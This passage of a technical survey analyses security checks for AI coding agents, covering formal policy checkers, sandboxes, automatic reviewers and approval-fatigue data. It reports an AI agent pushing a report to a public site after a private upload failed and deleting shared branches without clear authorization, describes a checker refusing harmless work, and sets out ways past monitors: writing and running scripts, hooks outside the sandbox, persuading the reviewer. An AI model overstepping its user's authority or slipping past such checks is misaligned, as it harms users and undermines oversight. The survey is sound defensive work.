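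Over 801 test cases, FAVA made the right decision 90.5% of the time, with 7 false allows and 69 false refusals. It made no mistakes on two collections, totalling 225 cases, that supplied structured information or labelled records of earlier steps. The other 576 cases required it to interpret ordinary text. It allowed only 3 of the 72 harmless actions among them and got 500 cases right in total, fewer than the 504 that a program refusing everything would have got right. FAVA blocks whatever it finds ambiguous, without asking anyone, so the model's uncertainty mostly led to refusals. One refusal stopped an agent from posting an apology because the apology quoted the offensive remark it was about.

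Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, move the solver to an earlier stage. A language model drafts a policy from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and attacks that got through. The policy applies to a record with a fixed set of fields, such as whether an argument came from a trusted source. For each security requirement A, the solver looks for a record r and a decision v that satisfy

Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v).

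A solution is a case in which the policy breaks the requirement, so the model revises its draft. Once no solution remains for any requirement, administrators review the policy and freeze it. The proof covers every possible record, but people have to supply the requirements. At run time, a language model still fills in some of the record's fields, and if it marks an attacker's address as trusted, the system will correctly apply the policy to a false record.

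In tests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ActGov with any of four models. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often depend on instructions from third parties, at most 0.7% of attacks did. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, ActGov reduced the share of harmless AgentDyn tasks that the agent completed from 76.7% to 60.0%. The share fell to 10.0% when the policy had been developed on AgentDojo's tasks instead. No attack succeeded in that test, but an agent that completes so few tasks is of little use. The 10.0% result may matter more than the better ones, because a company's staff will give the agent tasks that nobody anticipated when the policy was written.

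The solver and the set operations remove contradictions and rules that cannot work, which are tedious for people to find. Reviewers still have to check that the rules match what the company wants. NOMOS helps by storing the original sentence with each rule, but a sentence that produced no rule is easy to overlook, and the compiler drew candidate rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Reviewers should therefore go through the policy clause by clause and look for the rule that implements each one. Replaying past work is a useful second check, because a manager who cannot read a formal rule can still see that it would have blocked 47 ordinary payment requests.

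### Tools that do more than their descriptions

Even a perfect policy applies to a description of what a call will do. Let D(c) be the effects that the checker expects from a call c, and R(c) the effects it really has. The checker can establish that the policy Π permits everything in D(c). To conclude that Π permits everything in R(c), we also need

R(c) ⊆ D(c).

This second condition is an assumption about the tool, which someone else may have written and may later change. It failed in the Agenra test in which a tool deleted something its declaration didn't say it would delete. ShellPlan makes the same kind of assumption about `sort` and Git, and tests it.

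A good way to reduce the dependence is to have the tool enforce its own conditions. The retail tools in τ²-bench do this. For instance, a cancellation tool returns an error if the order is no longer pending. Reddy and colleagues found that their external checks added little there. This approach works for a company's own database, where the tool's author knows the rules, but not for a general-purpose program, whose author cannot know what each user wants to forbid.

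The condition fails most completely when the tool runs code that the agent supplies. An agent can write a script into the project folder, which most policies allow, and then run it with an approved interpreter such as Python. A filter that checks each call separately may correctly classify the first as "edits a project file" and the second as "starts Python", but neither label describes what the script does. This happens in ordinary work as well as in attacks, since a coding agent's job is to write and run programs.

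Users often grant this power without noticing, since an allowlist that includes a whole interpreter looks narrow but permits nearly anything. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands. It counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed a whole interpreter, which it considers essentially equivalent.

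Anthropic's automatic reviewer suspends these broad rules while it is active. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that any list of such rules will be incomplete. When the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer also tries to judge the script's contents. This closes much of the gap for short, plain scripts, but by Rice's theorem it can't close all of it. In practice, the reviewer may misjudge a long program well before any theoretical limit applies.

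### Paths around the gate

Anderson required the system to invoke a reference monitor on every access. FAVA and ActGov both assume this happens, but the assumption is doubtful for an agent on a developer's computer.

Some processes start without a tool call from the agent's model, so a filter on those calls does not check them. Examples include extensions, hooks and the start-up commands of local tool servers. NVIDIA points out that coding products often run these outside the sandbox.

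A theorem that limits which files an agent may write doesn't limit what trusted programs later do with those files. Suppose an agent writes a file in the project folder, as its policy allows. The next day an editor, a build system or the agent program itself reads the file and treats part of it as an instruction, with all the user's rights. The check correctly established that the agent only wrote a file, but it never covered the trusted program that caused the harm.

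*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats agents as a kind of operating system, concludes that the monitor must be outside the model and must also cover every path.

As a remedy, NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole development environment, including everything it starts, and banning agents from editing their own configuration files. The ban depends on a complete list of those files, and each new extension may add to the list.

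*Kairos* (2026) describes a design that doesn't need a list of the ways an agent can start a process. It places the model, its tools, its memory and every process they start inside one isolated environment, and puts the monitor at the boundary. The monitor doesn't need to distinguish effects of tool calls from effects of scripts. The design guarantees that every effect leaving the environment passes the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside can observe an effect the monitor refused. These guarantees hold however the agent behaves and whatever the monitor decides.

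These guarantees assume that the isolation, the monitor and the host computer work correctly, and that the company providing the model does not collude with the attacker. They also no longer apply once the monitor has released a file to the host, where a trusted program can read it and act on it like any other file. The monitor therefore has to judge the file by what programs that read it might do, and that judgment again depends on policy and description.

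### Bugs around verified software

The system around the checker can also fail. Two studies looked for bugs in software with machine-checked proofs, which meet a higher standard than ShellPlan's published proof sketches.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They read the code, tested it with a fuzzer for networks and files, and found 16 bugs:

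| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

The connecting code mostly failed because the proved part relied on something the real computer did not provide. One server was written as if a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part arrived. Another system used an algorithm that requires a reliable network, but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A third fault, similar to the parsing problems of command filters, was that one program wrote out a client's request in a way that meant the server could read part of the data as further commands.

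One of the specification bugs was that the specification did not forbid carrying out the same request twice, so a duplicated network packet could make the system repeat a request without contradicting the proof. Two of the faults in the tools were more worrying because they could make the verifier accept an incorrect program.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, although they looked for them specifically during a study of more than eight months. Such protocols are hard to get right, and the researchers found many protocol bugs when they reviewed known bugs in mature unverified systems. The 16 bugs they found in the verified systems were in connecting code, specifications and scripts. These parts typically came to a few hundred lines in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines, so a team can concentrate its testing there. The researchers built a test kit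 for these parts that detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Three prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed bugs, particularly in parts they did not study, such as the operating system. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) provide independent evidence from compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results, reporting more than 325 bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

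One of those compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its wrong-code bugs were in parts that the proof didn't cover. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers as saying that they used about six years of processor time testing CompCert. As of early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors. It also had none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler.

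Both studies support verification as a way to remove bugs from the part it covers. They also suggest looking outside that part for the remaining faults in a proved command filter. ShellPlan's audits fit this pattern, since the security faults that Li names from the first two involve files and Git, where the filter interacts with the rest of the computer. Yang and colleagues add that parsers, libraries and file handling usually remain in the trusted base. Parsing and file handling are a large part of a command filter's job.

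### What approval rates measure

When a checker escalates a decision to a person, its soundness theorem no longer applies. In its account of how it built the automatic reviewer, Anthropic mentions in passing that users accept 93% of permission prompts. It doesn't give the number of users or the period, or estimate how many prompts should have been refused. Its August 2026 announcement gives a newer figure of 97%.

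Anthropic presents these rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. That may be true, but the rates cannot establish it. Let h be the share of prompts that propose something dangerous, d the share of those that the user refuses, and f the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses. Then

approval rate = (1 − h)(1 − f) + h(1 − d).

If 7% of prompts are dangerous and the user refuses exactly those, the approval rate is 93%. The rate is also 93% if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and the user approves it but refuses 7% of the harmless ones out of impatience. Distinguishing the first user, who makes no mistakes, from the second, who provides no protection, requires measuring d.

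In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

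The testers knew that the study was an evaluation but had not been told which behaviour it measured, and none of their own work was at stake. A developer whose files are at risk might read more carefully, so 13.6% is not a reliable estimate for ordinary users. The fall during a session is better evidence of fatigue than any approval rate.

Combining the two kinds of review would also have helped little in this experiment. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have required a prompt for every call.

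The automatic reviewer also did better in real use. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from who the users were and what tasks they were doing.

Human judgment is still useful. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They probably reject many of those plans because of preferences about the work rather than danger, but the rejections show that people read plans. A product can ask fewer questions, phrase them in terms the user understands, and refuse the worst actions without asking. NVIDIA recommends company-wide prohibitions that no individual can override, and Claude Code's automatic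 mode has a category of actions, including sending secrets to outside services, that its reviewer is designed never to approve.

The automatic reviewer is itself a language model, so an agent might try to persuade it. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's explanations and all tool results from the reviewer's input, leaving the user's messages and the proposed calls. An early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. Anthropic advises against using the reviewer in place of careful human review for important production systems.

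### Keeping the sandbox independent of the filter

A sandbox can contain many of these failures because it limits what a command can do without having to interpret it. If the operating system blocks writing outside the project folder, it blocks a misread command, a tool with a false description and a script the agent just wrote alike. NVIDIA suggests that good operating-system limits should make lists of commands redundant, except as protection against mistakes in the sandbox's own settings.

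This works only if the filter's verdict cannot change the sandbox. Let F be the event that the filter approves a prohibited command, and S the event that the sandbox lets its effect through. Then

P(harm) = P(F) × P(S given F).

If approval turns the sandbox off, the last factor is 1, and the sandbox provides no protection when the filter makes a mistake. Li found that approvals relaxed the sandbox in one product. When that product's read-only sandbox stayed on, none of 83 harmful test commands made a lasting change to a file.

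A practical reason for tying the two together is that some legitimate commands need access that the sandbox blocks, and a user who has just approved a command expects it to work. A product can provide that access by asking for it separately, so that letting a command run and letting it write outside the project remain different decisions. NVIDIA wants the user to approve each such exception every time, because one approval covering all later uses would permanently weaken the sandbox.

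Using an independent filter and sandbox protects against a mistake in one of them, but both can still fail if they omit the same requirement. For example, if the same administrator writes both configurations and forgets that a folder contains customer records, both will permit an agent to read those records.

The sandbox also cannot distinguish wanted effects from unwanted ones when its rules permit both. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A network rule that allows the site for ordinary work would have let the report through. Anthropic's reviewer now checks whether a destination is public or private before code leaves the computer, which requires judging what the transfer means as well as checking its address.

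Knowing a command's destination is sometimes not enough to decide whether to allow it. Anthropic recorded a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a Git project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Deleting either set could comply with the written policy and stay inside the sandbox, and a correct proof would cover either deletion. Anthropic's reviewer usually recognizes the danger in cases like this, but it makes mistakes in deciding whether the user's words covered the action. The company has not found a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixes this without unacceptable drawbacks. Only the user knows which branches they meant, so the agent has to ask, preferably by listing the branches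 instead of showing the command.
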